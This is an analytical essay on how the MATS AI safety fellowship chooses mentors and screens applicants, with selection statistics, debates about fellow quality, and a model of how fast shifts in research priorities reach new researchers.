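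The band helps an agenda only if the advisors who doubt it still give it moderate ratings. If those advisors rated work outside their preferred agenda 4 instead of 5, the agent foundations applicants would average 4.5 and fall below the band, so staff would have to break their rule of thumb to accept any of them.

Starting again from the original ratings, suppose two advisors switch their preference from evaluations to control. The average for control rises to 7.0 and the average for evaluations falls to 6.6. All ten control applicants now pass automatically, and the evaluations applicants compete for the remaining five places. A cut-off can amplify a modest change of opinion in this way. Control's support among advisors has risen from 30% to 50%, but its share of mentors has risen from 20% to 67%.

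The real process should be less abrupt, because applicants vary in quality and advisors mostly rate people in their own fields. If only specialists had rated each applicant in the example, all 30 would have averaged 9, however many advisors preferred each agenda. Selection would then depend on how strictly each group of specialists rated. The winter 2024-25 figures are closer to this case. Half the advisors worked on interpretability, yet interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate, although MATS had also planned to reduce the field's share.

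Small fields are still at a disadvantage. Only one advisor worked on agent foundations, so almost every applicant in that field must have received at least two ratings from people outside it. MATS's attention to specialists' ratings helps, but it also gives one person a lot of influence over which mentors are chosen for an agenda.

Rating mentors one at a time also makes it hard to account for how they complement one another, which the executives had considered very important a year earlier. An advisor can give ten control researchers an 8 each without having to consider whether the cohort needs all ten. In the 2024-25 process, staff considered this mainly when they chose from the diversity band and divided the places.

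### The dispute over anonymous advisors

When MATS first described this process, it gave totals for the advisors' fields and types of employer, but not their names. One reader objected that knowing some advisors were interested in control, or had worked at an AI company, would not help an outsider decide whether to trust their judgement. The reader wanted names, which would also make particular people accountable.

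MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It argued that advisors, like anonymous journal reviewers, could be more honest if they did not fear reprisals, and that the integrity of the process would depend on MATS's staff and main funders, who acted as the editors. The critic answered that anonymous peer review was a fairly recent practice with a poor record, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named publicly.

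MATS later did much as the critic suggested. It published the names of ten of the 12 advisors, leaving out two who had asked not to be named, and kept everyone's ratings private. All ten also advised on the summer 2025 cohort, for which MATS named five more advisors, including Ben Garfinkel and Caspar Oesterheld.

At least five of the ten named advisors have also been MATS mentors. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd listed Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Lee Sharkey and Marius Hobbhahn among the mentors. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. But someone who has spent years on an agenda may sincerely overrate other people's work on it, and declaring conflicts would not reveal that. The overlap also gives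 leaders of established agendas a say in whether new ones get mentors.

Readers can't tell from names alone whether staff followed the ratings. They could check if MATS published the average rating in each track and the number of mentors it accepted from the diversity band. Neither figure would reveal an individual advisor's opinion, except perhaps in a field with a single specialist.

### Funders' influence on the mentor pool

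Funders can indirectly affect which mentors MATS chooses. Writing about its summer 2023 cohort, MATS acknowledged that its mentor portfolio was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". MATS largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for a wider range of donors. The following winter, its staff wrote that the number of fellows they could support depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors.

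Kidd told Haimes about a less direct influence. From the beginning, he had tried to understand how Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made its decisions, and to build a better version of the same process. To do this, he recruited as advisors to MATS the experts whom the funder consulted or would consult. Coefficient Giving liked the system and increased its funding for MATS over time.

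Haimes suggested that MATS was therefore choosing its mentors to suit its funder. Kidd denied this, saying that MATS and Coefficient Giving had discussed the research more closely in the early days, but that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting Coefficient Giving. He thought other funders were more selective about the research they wanted MATS to support, partly because they were looking for gaps that Coefficient Giving had left.

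Both men could be right. A funder has little reason to intervene if the people it trusts are already making the decisions. But the same experts may also influence both which organisations get grants and which agendas get fellows. If they changed their minds together, money and newcomers could move in the same direction at once. That would speed up a good pivot but make a mistaken one harder to notice, because the new grants and fellows would look like two separate signs of confidence in the agenda.

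MATS's funding has not become more diverse since 2023. Its *Financial Transparency* page lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. Coefficient Giving gave about $15.5 million and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave another $4.6 million, together 96% of the total. In 2024 Coefficient Giving gave about 65% of $6.2 million. Much of the rest came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had previously handled MATS's finances and may have been passing on other donors' money, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

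Some staff of the main funder, Coefficient Giving, have also become mentors. The mentors MATS listed around its autumn 2026 cohort include three of them, all with experience in biosecurity.

### How selection works in 2026

MATS accepted every researcher who applied to mentor in summer 2022, mostly because Kidd had made his choices before anyone applied. It accepted about 44% of applicants for winter 2024-25, and a reader's count suggests just under half for summer 2025. For winter 2026, it accepted 27%. As the rate falls, the mix of mentors depends less on who applies and more on how MATS chooses among them.

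For summer 2026 the rate was lower still. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had rejected about 80% of its 275 applicants. Thirty advisors reviewed and rated the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40% on the ratings alone, then chose roughly another 10% of applicants from the half in between. So around 27 mentors got in automatically, and about 137 applicants competed for another 27 or so places. MATS gives the cohort's total as 100 mentors, probably because it counts people who mentor jointly or added others later.

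For applicants in the middle group who had mentored before, staff relied on ratings from previous fellows and MATS staff. For new applicants, they listed agendas they thought deserved a boost, picked mentors for those, then filled the remaining places on merit. Kidd said that MATS had often supported marginal agendas this way, and that 20 long shots could together make up a large part of the portfolio.

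Staff therefore have more room to correct the advisors than a simple ranking would give them. But using past ratings favours returning mentors, whether or not their agenda is still promising. A newcomer in the middle group has no record with MATS, while an established mentor whose fellows were happy can stay in even if advisors have become less enthusiastic about the work. Good mentoring is worth rewarding in itself, but rewarding it could slow a pivot if most of the experienced mentors worked on the older agenda.

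The committee of advisors still influences the mix most. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the committee's ratings were the "primary determination" of which tracks MATS supported, though MATS also made some picks for diversity because the committee might be biased. His example was governance. The committee has historically rated governance applicants relatively low, although it includes many governance researchers, and governance has stayed at about the same share of the programme for two years. Kidd thought that good governance research might be harder to do, and that it was harder to see which projects would lead to action.

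Critics of MATS's technical focus could read the same ratings as a sign that the committee undervalues governance. The ratings alone are not enough to show whether this is true, because they combine a judgement about the applicant with a judgement about the agenda. If advisors scored the two separately, staff could see whether they were turning down weak researchers or an unpopular subject.

MATS also tries to check its choices against later outcomes, such as where its fellows find work. But it relies partly on the same committee to decide which employers matter most. If the advisors undervalued an agenda, they might also undervalue the organisations working on it, and jobs there would look like less successful placements. Kidd mentioned other measures, including citations and Coefficient Giving's funding decisions, which he called only somewhat independent. He conceded that it was still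 hard to tell what would have happened without MATS.

The order of decisions has not changed since 2023. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asked applicants to apply to particular streams. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS matches them using both rankings. By autumn, MATS was taking applications from mentors for summer 2027.

### Mentors at other fellowships

Some other programmes leave more of the choice to mentors. In 2025 SPAR let mentors run as many projects as they had time for. It paid neither mentors nor participants, although it covered computing costs for some projects. MARS, a part-time programme that begins with a week in Cambridge, asked for mentors with moderate to advanced experience and let them choose their own projects. Programmes like these can add a project more cheaply than MATS, which pays for fellows' housing, food and offices. They therefore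 have less need to rank agendas, and their mix of work should depend more on who volunteers to mentor.

In 2024 a reader of MATS's retrospective pointed out that ERA, another fellowship, planned to have two thirds of its fellows work on governance or technical governance, and thought MATS should move closer to that split. Kidd replied that MATS was limited by the supply of mentors, partly because ERA, GovAI and similar programmes were already making good use of the people available. He has since argued that MATS need not give governance more weight than its committee recommends, because larger governance programmes already exist.

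If programmes specialise in this way, MATS's mentor pool can be heavily technical even if the field's whole intake is not. But an agenda may still go uncovered if every programme assumes that another will cover it. If programmes jointly published a count of mentors and places by agenda before each round of applications, they could spot such gaps in time to recruit for them.

The programmes are also connected through the mentors MATS turns down. Kidd told Haimes that at least 100 rejected mentors had been good enough to accept, and that for two or three years he had passed such names to every suitable programme he could find. Researchers whose agendas the committee rates poorly can therefore still train newcomers, though often part-time and with less money. These referrals may add less variety to the field if Kidd's standard of quality relies on the committee's ratings, because the agendas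 it likes least may then be missing from his list too.

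## How applicants are screened

MATS chooses its mentors first, then finds fellows for them. Each stream used to review its own applicants, but MATS began to centralise this work for winter 2026. For summer 2026, it used a language model to score applicants before mentors reviewed them. Mentors still make the final choice, but only from applicants who have passed a common screen.

The figures for summer 2026 come mainly from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's data dated 10 May. MATS's own pages agree with it where they overlap. The *Summer 2026* page describes a multi-stage process for 120 fellows, and *How to get into MATS* says that the programme selects about 4–7% of applicants. Neither page gives the number of applications.

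### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and ticked the tracks, or broad research areas, that interested them. A language model screened out those clearly below a minimum standard. In the second stage, it graded the rest against written criteria, and those with the best scores advanced. In the third stage, applicants chose particular streams. Mentors could test or interview them, and then ranked the people they wanted.

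| Point reached | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream tested, interviewed or ranked them | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

By this count, MATS turned away almost two thirds of applicants before mentors reviewed their applications. The figures in the middle of the table are less certain than those at either end, because another part of the analysis gives 1,059 as the number of applicants who reached the third stage.

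MATS has become much more competitive since it first took open applications. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, gave an acceptance rate of 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025, or about 7% in 2025 when counting only applicants who completed every stage. The number of applicants rose from 878 for winter 2024-25 to about 2,200 for summer 2026.

Applicants could tick several tracks, and 76% ticked empirical research, which mostly means experiments on AI models. Of the applicants who ticked it, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 3.7% of everyone else. The choice of mentors had already largely determined how many places each kind of research had, so this difference doesn't show that the screen was biased towards empirical work.

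The theory track seems to have lacked places rather than suitable applicants. Streams ranked 10.9% of applicants who ticked theory, the highest figure for any track, but fewer than half of those ranked got an offer, compared with almost three quarters for empirical research. The comparison is rough, since someone who ticked theory might have been ranked by an empirical stream.

Most of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined one of their top three streams, with 40 joining their first choice and 26 their second or third. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one they had not listed, often because they had not submitted a list. So some newcomers' first agenda depends partly on which mentor will take them.

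### The score for empirical applicants

For the empirical track, MATS combined grades for research skills (*R*), technical execution (*T*) and soft skills (*P*):

score = 0.50 × *m* × *R* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *P*

The multiplier *m* depends on how closely an applicant's experience matches the streams they want to join. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%).

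Suppose an applicant gets 80 out of 100 for research skills and 70 for each of the others. With direct experience, the total score is 40 + 24.5 + 10.5 = 75. With adjacent experience it is 69, and with distant experience it is 59. Raising the research skills score to 100 would bring the applicant with distant experience only to 65, which is still ten points below the applicant with 80 for research skills and direct experience.

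This could slow a pivot. Someone who has spent three years on interpretability has direct experience for an interpretability stream, but might have only adjacent experience for a control stream, and would then lose points by trying to move. The multiplier could also leave the mentors of a new agenda with fewer strong candidates, because hardly anyone has worked on it yet. But a 12-week programme leaves little time to learn a field from scratch, which is a good reason to value direct experience.

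MATS set the weights by judgement, and the analysis then used AUC (area under the curve) to test how well the score predicted mentors' choices. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The AUC was 0.82 across all empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the third stage. The first figure is inflated because most applicants with low scores never reached the mentors who could have ranked them.

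The exact weights hardly matter. *Are the composite weights right?* reports an AUC of 0.67 for MATS's weights, 0.68 for equal weights on all five grades and 0.71 for weights fitted to the data, with wide margins of error. Changing the multipliers improved the AUC by less than 0.01. However, all these tests measure accuracy against the mentors' rankings. If mentors underrate people from other fields, a formula that underrates the same people will look accurate.

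MATS advanced some applicants whose scores would have ruled them out, and the results suggest that the score misses some good candidates. Fourteen advanced because they were in the top 10% on a coding test, and streams ranked five of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. MATS also added 118 people whom the language model had recommended for particular streams, and streams ranked 11% of them. These routes could help a new agenda if MATS used them for people whose experience is far from the agenda but whose other work is strong.

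### Understanding or agreement

A theory of change is an account of how a piece of work is supposed to reduce the risk from AI. MATS gives each applicant a "theory-of-change" score from 0 to 100, but the score measures only how closely the applicant's ranking of a set of AI risks matches a reference ranking.

*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by theory-of-change score. Streams ranked 3.8% of the lowest fifth, 5.3%, 8.4% and 10.5% of the next three, and 15.1% of the highest. The association is real but modest. The AUC is 0.65, which means that a randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time. Streams did not rank about 85% of the highest fifth, and a rule that excluded the lowest fifth would have removed about 17 applicants whom streams ranked.

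The analysis attributes most of the association to the earlier stages, where people with low scores were more likely to drop out. But its own figures don't fit that explanation well. Among empirical applicants who reached the third stage, the AUC was still 0.61, about three quarters as far above chance. The gap also remained among people whom a stream had tested, interviewed or ranked. About 24% of those in the lowest fifth of scores ended up ranked, compared with 49% of those in the highest fifth.

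One explanation is that the score measures how well applicants understand AI risk. People who have thought carefully about it may rank the risks much as experts do, and may also have better research ideas. Another is that the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference ordering, and mentors may prefer applicants who share that view of which risks matter most. A well-informed applicant who ranked the concentration of power higher than the reference does would then lose points for a reasonable disagreement.

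Both explanations predict this correlation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Mentors chose who was ranked, and they may value both understanding and agreement. Applicants may also acquire the two together. The number of AI safety activities on an application barely predicted ranking (an AUC of 0.53), but years of involvement predicted it nearly as well as the theory-of-change score (0.60). Someone who spends years around the field will probably learn a lot about AI risk and also pick up the field's prevailing opinions.

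MATS could separate the two explanations by asking applicants for the best argument against their own ordering and having graders mark it without seeing the ordering. If applicants whose orderings were closer to the reference were still more likely to be ranked than others with equally good arguments, agreement would be the better explanation. MATS could also check whether fellows with high scores later do better research.

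Whether the score rewards agreement or measures understanding matters most during a change of strategy. If it rewards agreement, an old reference ordering would count against the people who changed their minds first. Once MATS updated the ordering, the score would favour people who already held the new view, and so amplify the change. A score that measured understanding would have neither effect.

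### References and earlier applications

A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was more strongly associated with success than any other kind. Streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had one and 7.2% of those who did not. The second group includes 412 people with no recorded references, many of whom had probably dropped out early. Excluding them raises the second figure to about 9%, which is still less than half the first.

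Such references seem to be less useful for predicting how well people do once they arrive. In the winter 2026 cohort, mentors gave the 32 fellows with a reference an average of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. Having a reference added nothing to the prediction once the analysis accounted for MATS's central review scores. The sample is small, but this suggests that reviewers had already picked up any information about an applicant's ability that the reference contained. Giving references extra weight would then mostly reward people for having contacts in the field.

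Those contacts usually come from earlier work or training in AI safety, on whatever agendas were open to newcomers at the time. Selecting on references therefore ties each cohort to earlier ones. Selecting people who have applied before might do the same. Streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, mostly because returning applicants were more likely to pass the early stages. Some will have gained experience since their rejection in an agenda that mentors offered in the previous round.

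Kidd told Haimes that MATS looks for the people it can move fastest into leading research or fieldbuilding, not those for whom it would make the biggest difference. This gives the programme a reason to favour applicants who are already well prepared. This approach should produce research leaders sooner, but it gives less weight to how an applicant would have developed without MATS.

### What different streams look for

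All empirical applicants got the same kind of score, but mentors in different agendas preferred different applicants. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how each grade affected an applicant's chances, holding the other grades constant. The table converts its results into odds ratios, so a figure of 2 means that an applicant whose grade was one standard deviation higher had twice the odds of being ranked by a stream in that group.

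| Streams | Research skills | Machine-learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Evaluations | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Control and oversight | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Each group of streams ranked only 41 to 60 people, so the smaller differences could be chance. The importance of mathematics to interpretability streams stands out. (The analysis's written summary describes control streams as strongly averse to mathematics, but its own figures show a slight preference for it.)

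Mathematics makes up only 7% of the central score, while machine-learning engineering makes up 17.5%. Two applicants might be identical except that one gets 100 for mathematics and 60 for machine-learning engineering, and the other gets the reverse. The stronger engineer would score 4.2 points higher overall. If the cut-off fell between them, interpretability mentors would never see the stronger mathematician, whom they would probably have preferred.

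The central score can therefore affect who enters an agenda even when it does not affect how many people do. MATS would have to revise the weights whenever its mix of mentors changed much. Otherwise, new mentors would be choosing from applicants selected to suit the old ones. The analysis recommends giving each stream a separate advisory score for its kind of research. This would help only applicants who had already reached the third stage, unless MATS also used that score to decide who reaches it.

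After the first stage of the winter 2027 round, MATS gave empirical applicants one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they could apply to streams. Applicants in the other tracks went straight to choosing streams.

### How well applications predict performance

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared those ratings with what MATS had known when people applied. Application data explained 8% of the variance in ratings for winter 2024-25, 34% for summer 2025 and 26% for winter 2026. The analysis gives the overall figure as less than 25%, although two of the three cohorts were above that. "About a quarter at most" is still a fair description, because each comparison used several pieces of information about only 55 to 67 fellows,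 and chance alone could then make the data seem to explain around 10%.

These figures cover only people whom MATS accepted, so they leave out the applicants with the weakest records. The screen may therefore be better at rejecting unsuitable people than at ranking the good ones. The analysis reaches much the same conclusion and describes fine distinctions among the strongest applicants as largely guesswork.

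The ratings are also imperfect. In every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026, one overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation across the four ratings. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments tends to give them a high mark for knowledge of AI safety as well, so it is hard to tell from the ratings whether fellows understand the risks they are working on.

In the three cohorts for which data exist, applicants with higher marks on a standard coding test were much more likely to get in (AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78), but the marks had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. A good publication record more consistently predicted both those ratings and whether fellows went on to publish. Selecting on publications also favours people who have already spent time in research, and perhaps those who work on topics that are easy to publish.

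### Execution or strategic judgement

Kidd argued in his 2025 post that AI safety needed more founders and should grow faster. He thought programmes like MATS could protect the field's quality by keeping their standards high, and wrote in the comments that the bar at MATS had risen with every cohort for four years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed. He thought the typical participant had got worse over several cohorts. He wrote that half of them "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk" by the end of the programme. They might be better machine-learning researchers, but he considered them less valuable to the field.

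Kidd thought the claim about half the participants was wrong. He cited the falling acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had improved. He thought Habryka was noticing a move from theoretical to empirical mentors. Fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, which Kidd thought was good.

Habryka answered that he would expect a falling acceptance rate if more people were tailoring their applications to whatever MATS measured. He also suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors mainly wanted machine-learning skill. Kidd called this reading "basically correct", but saw it as a strength. He said that many of the mentors Habryka himself respected looked for research ability and thought that people could learn strategy on the job.

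The later analysis weakens Kidd's evidence. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026, although they may have risen before that. The coding test did not predict ratings. The stable ratings don't support Habryka either, because they mostly reflect a general impression and mentors' expectations may have changed.

In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen describes attending the fourth and eighth cohorts. Some people in the later one seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. This suggests that Habryka had noticed something real but exaggerated it. Lermen guessed that quality had fallen slightly, though the earlier cohort had included more very weak participants.

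Part of the change may come from the pool of applicants rather than from screening. One commenter on Kidd's post suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that later, larger cohorts had to include more newcomers because those people had already been through the programme. If so, a stricter test of understanding would help MATS find the well-informed applicants who remain, but could not bring back the pool it had in 2022.

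Richard Ngo, a researcher who has mentored for MATS, doubted that concern about existential risk was the right test for technical researchers. He was more interested in people who wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. Most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session struck him as shallow, which he partly blamed on incentives, since fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily evaluate. In 2017 he had spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety and had produced only some blog posts. For his latest MATS cohort, he had chosen people who would be happy to do the same. Habryka said he could be excited about a programme of that kind, but for his own organisation he still wanted people who cared about existential risk.

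The dispute is largely about whether fellows need to judge for themselves which work matters. Kidd's approach leaves much of that judgement to mentors and the advisors who choose them. Fellows selected for their ability to carry out research can follow a change of strategy quickly, because they only need a mentor who has changed direction. But Habryka pointed out that employers' demand for skilled researchers pushes training programmes in the same direction, whether or not those employers are doing what the field most needs. Fellows with strategic judgement would be better able to notice when an agenda had stopped making sense, but only if MATS selects people who can revise their views, not simply people who hold the currently favoured ones.

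Kidd expected mentors to care more about strategy as AI took over more of the experimental work. MATS could prepare for this without overruling them. A commenter on Lermen's post had wanted to leave the choice almost entirely to mentors, but came to think that they might focus too much on finishing the current project. MATS could balance this, the commenter thought, by considering applicants' long-term promise, and had plenty of room to do so because it had 100 applicants for every place. But in summer 2026 MATS had about 17 applicants for every offer, and only about six per offer had reached the third stage, so asking for more strategic understanding would probably mean giving up some technical skill.

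## How long a change of strategy takes to reach new researchers

A fellow who started at MATS in June 2026 joined a mentor whom the programme had probably chosen about six months earlier, and may stay in an extension until September 2027. Opinion about which agendas matter can change a lot in that time. After the extension, the fellow has to find an employer with someone senior enough to supervise them, and many employers have nobody available.

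### The shortage of supervisors

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for a 2026 study of the people AI safety organisations need. Plenty of talented junior researchers were entering the field, but technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation may be unable to grow quickly even when it has the money.

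Organisations respond by hiring people who need little supervision. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. Fellowships help because they let researchers watch someone work for months. But some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

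The study summarises one interviewer's impressions and does not tally the answers. MATS also chose the organisations and runs the kind of programme that the findings support. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount.

Supervisors can be in short supply even when many researchers want to mentor at MATS, because someone with time to mentor two fellows for a summer may not have time to manage another permanent junior colleague. For the cohort described in MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor, and 57 mentors took 98 fellows. Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week over about three months, and MATS provides housing, a stipend and research managers who help with stalled projects. An employer has to supervise a new hire for years and has to deal with the consequences if the person turns out to be unsuitable.

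Some would-be mentors are also less able than the supervisors employers want. That is probably not the main explanation, since Kidd thought at least 100 of the mentors MATS had rejected were good enough.

MATS has more mentors than places, while employers have more candidates than they can supervise. With more money, MATS could train more people within a year, but many of them might struggle to find jobs. The shortage of supervisors would ease only as some of today's junior researchers became able to supervise others.

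The shortage of supervisors should be most severe in a new agenda. If an established agenda has 60 senior researchers, a new one has ten, and each researcher can supervise three juniors, then the established agenda has room for 180 juniors and the new one for 30, even if everyone agrees that the new one deserves more people. Each senior researcher who switches also moves three junior places to the new agenda, so a change of strategy depends heavily on a small number of people changing their work.

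### The calendar for summer 2026

The application dates come from MATS's announcement of the summer 2026 cohort. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), a notice sent to a mathematics mailing list, gives the exact dates of the main programme. The extension usually starts about two weeks after the main programme.

| Step | Date | Months since MATS chose mentors |
|---|---|---|
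| MATS has chosen most mentors | Mid-December 2025 (estimate) | 0 |
| Applicants complete the general application | 16 December to 18 January | 0 to 1 |
| Applicants take tests and interviews | Late January to March 2026 | 1½ to 3½ |
| MATS makes offers | Mid-March to early April | 3 to 4 |
| Main programme | 1 June to 21 August | 5½ to 8 |
| Extension starts | Early September | 8½ |
| Six-month extension ends | Early March 2027 | 14½ |
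| Twelve-month extension ends | Early September 2027 | 20½ |

The first date is an estimate based on the previous cohort. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* listed confirmed mentors for winter 2026 before most streams opened for applications in late August 2025, over four months before the programme began. If MATS followed the same order for summer 2026, it had chosen most of the mentors by mid-December, and the advisors who rated them had formed their opinions before then.

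The delay therefore depends on when a newcomer counts as part of the field. It is about five and a half months if fellows count from their first day, and between 14 and 21 months if they count only after an extension. The longer delay is relevant to most fellows, because about 75% continue into an extension. MATS estimates that extensions make up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme, which fits extensions of six months. If they all lasted a year, the share would be about 76%.

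Extensions have also become longer. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for winter 2026 listed extensions of four to six months; they now last six to twelve. Longer extensions give fellows time to develop the independence that employers want, but may keep them on an agenda that MATS chose more than a year before.

A change of opinion may also come just after a round of mentor selection. The application deadlines in 2026 were 18 January, 7 June and 6 September, so the wait for the next round would be roughly three to five months. The first fellows to work under mentors chosen after the change might therefore start five to ten months after it. The third cohort, which MATS added in 2026, shortens the wait for the next round but not the time between choosing mentors and starting work. For summer 2027, MATS will again open applications in mid-December, and the programme will start on 1 June.

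Nanda's stream partly avoids the delay. About 32 candidates joined a five-week online exploration phase starting on 2 February, and about eight were due to continue to the main programme in June. Those who continued would have started learning the stream's methods four months before most of the cohort arrived.

Other streams can update their topics after choosing their fellows. Fellows in the megastream get their projects in the second week, so their work can reflect mentors' views in June rather than the views MATS's advisors held in December. The mentor pool can also change, and the May 2026 analysis of MATS's data lists three streams that dropped out before or during the summer cohort.

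### A model of the intake

A simple model can show how much these delays matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not measurements. It has five quantities:

- *s* is the share of the field's researchers who work on an agenda.
- *f* is the share that people in the field now think would be best.
- *m* is the agenda's share of the intake.
- *x* is the yearly rate at which established researchers close the gap between *s* and *f*.
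- *g* is the number of people who enter each year, as a fraction of the field.

Consider a field of *N* people over a short time d*t*. It gains *gN*d*t* newcomers, of whom a fraction *m* work on the agenda. The agenda's share becomes (*sN* + *mgN*d*t*)/(*N* + *gN*d*t*), which is a change of about *g*(*m* − *s*)d*t*. Over the same time, established researchers change the share by *x*(*f* − *s*)d*t*. Ignoring departures, the two effects together give

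d*s*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *s*) + *g*(*m* − *s*)

Suppose first that newcomers divide among agendas just as the field already does, so that *m* = *s*. The second term is then zero, and newcomers don't affect how fast a pivot happens. If *x* is 0.1, the gap between the actual share and the favoured share halves in ln 2/0.1, or 6.9 years.

If newcomers instead follow current opinion, *m* = *f* and the gap closes at a rate of *x* + *g*. With *g* at 0.3, it halves in ln 2/0.4, or 1.7 years. This amplification makes the change four times as fast. A lower intake would weaken the effect only slightly. With *g* at 0.21, which matches McAleese's estimate of growth in technical staff, the gap would halve in 2.2 years.

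The delay matters when opinion reverses. Suppose an agenda has 30% of the field and is still growing because people think it should have 50%. New results persuade them that 20% would be better. Programmes have already chosen their mentors, so half of new researchers still work on the agenda for the next 18 months. Eighteen months is about midway between when a six-month extension would end and when a twelve-month one would.

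At first, established researchers reduce the agenda's share by one percentage point a year (0.1 × 0.10), but newcomers raise it by six (0.3 × 0.20). The share therefore rises to about 36% after 18 months. It starts to fall only then, when the intake follows the new opinion. The table compares this with an intake that copies the field and one that follows the new opinion immediately.

| Years after opinion changes | Intake copies the field | Intake follows the new opinion immediately | Intake follows it after 18 months |
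|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 27% | 23% | 29% |
| 5 | 26% | 21% | 24% |

With the delay, the agenda takes about 2.6 years to get back to 30%. But after about three and a half years, its share is lower than it would have been if newcomers had copied the field. An intake that follows opinion late can therefore do better in the end, if opinion stays the same for long enough. If people change their minds again after two years, the field will have spent most of that time further from where they wanted it.

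The result is sensitive to the length of the delay. If fellows count as part of the field from their first day, the delay is five and a half months and the share peaks at 32%. In that case, it takes about 15 months for the delayed intake to overtake one that copies the field.

The rise also depends on how quickly established researchers adjust. In this example, they would have to close the gap at a rate of more than 60% a year to prevent any rise. The rise also happens only if opinion reverses while the agenda is still growing. If the agenda had already reached the old target of 50%, newcomers who followed the old opinion would choose the agenda in the same proportion as the existing field, and would only slow its decline.

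The model leaves out mentors who change topic during a programme and take their fellows with them. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, from August 2025, Nanda told applicants that his interests had "changed a fair bit" from some of his earlier work. Team Shard, a MATS stream, has run projects ranging from steering models' behaviour to removing their knowledge, and a former fellow praised it as a place where people could "pivot frequently".

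Suppose that in the example a fraction *q* of newcomers change topic with their mentors and divide among agendas according to the new opinion. The agenda's share of the intake is then 0.5 − 0.3*q*. If *q* is above about 56%, the agenda's share of the field starts falling immediately, even though MATS chose the mentors under the old opinion. How often researchers change topic therefore matters at least as much as the calendar.

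The shortage of supervisors has the opposite effect, because it can keep *m* below *f* in a growing agenda. Imagine a field of 1,000 people in which 10% work on a new agenda and most people think 50% should. Three hundred newcomers arrive each year, but the agenda has only 20 senior researchers, who can each take three of them. The agenda can therefore take at most 60 newcomers, or 20% of the intake, so its share of the field initially grows by seven percentage points a year instead of 16.

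Departures would make no difference if people left every agenda at the same rate, but would speed up a pivot if they left the unpopular agenda faster. The model also treats *f* as a single number that everyone accepts, but in practice people disagree about it, and the best share may depend on how many people an agenda already has. It is useful for new researchers to follow the majority's opinion quickly only if that opinion is better than the one it replaced.

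### Gluts and shortages of engineers

Economists have long studied a similar problem in engineering. Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) is the classic account. The model is named after the cobweb pattern that wages and employment trace on a graph of supply and demand.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the cycle using the founding of NASA in 1958. Employers suddenly wanted more engineers, but a degree took four years, so at first they could only compete for the existing ones. Wages rose and employers complained of a shortage. High wages attracted more students, who all graduated about four years later. There were then more engineers than employers would hire at those wages, so wages fell and people began to talk of a glut. Fewer students enrolled,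 and four years later engineers were scarce again.

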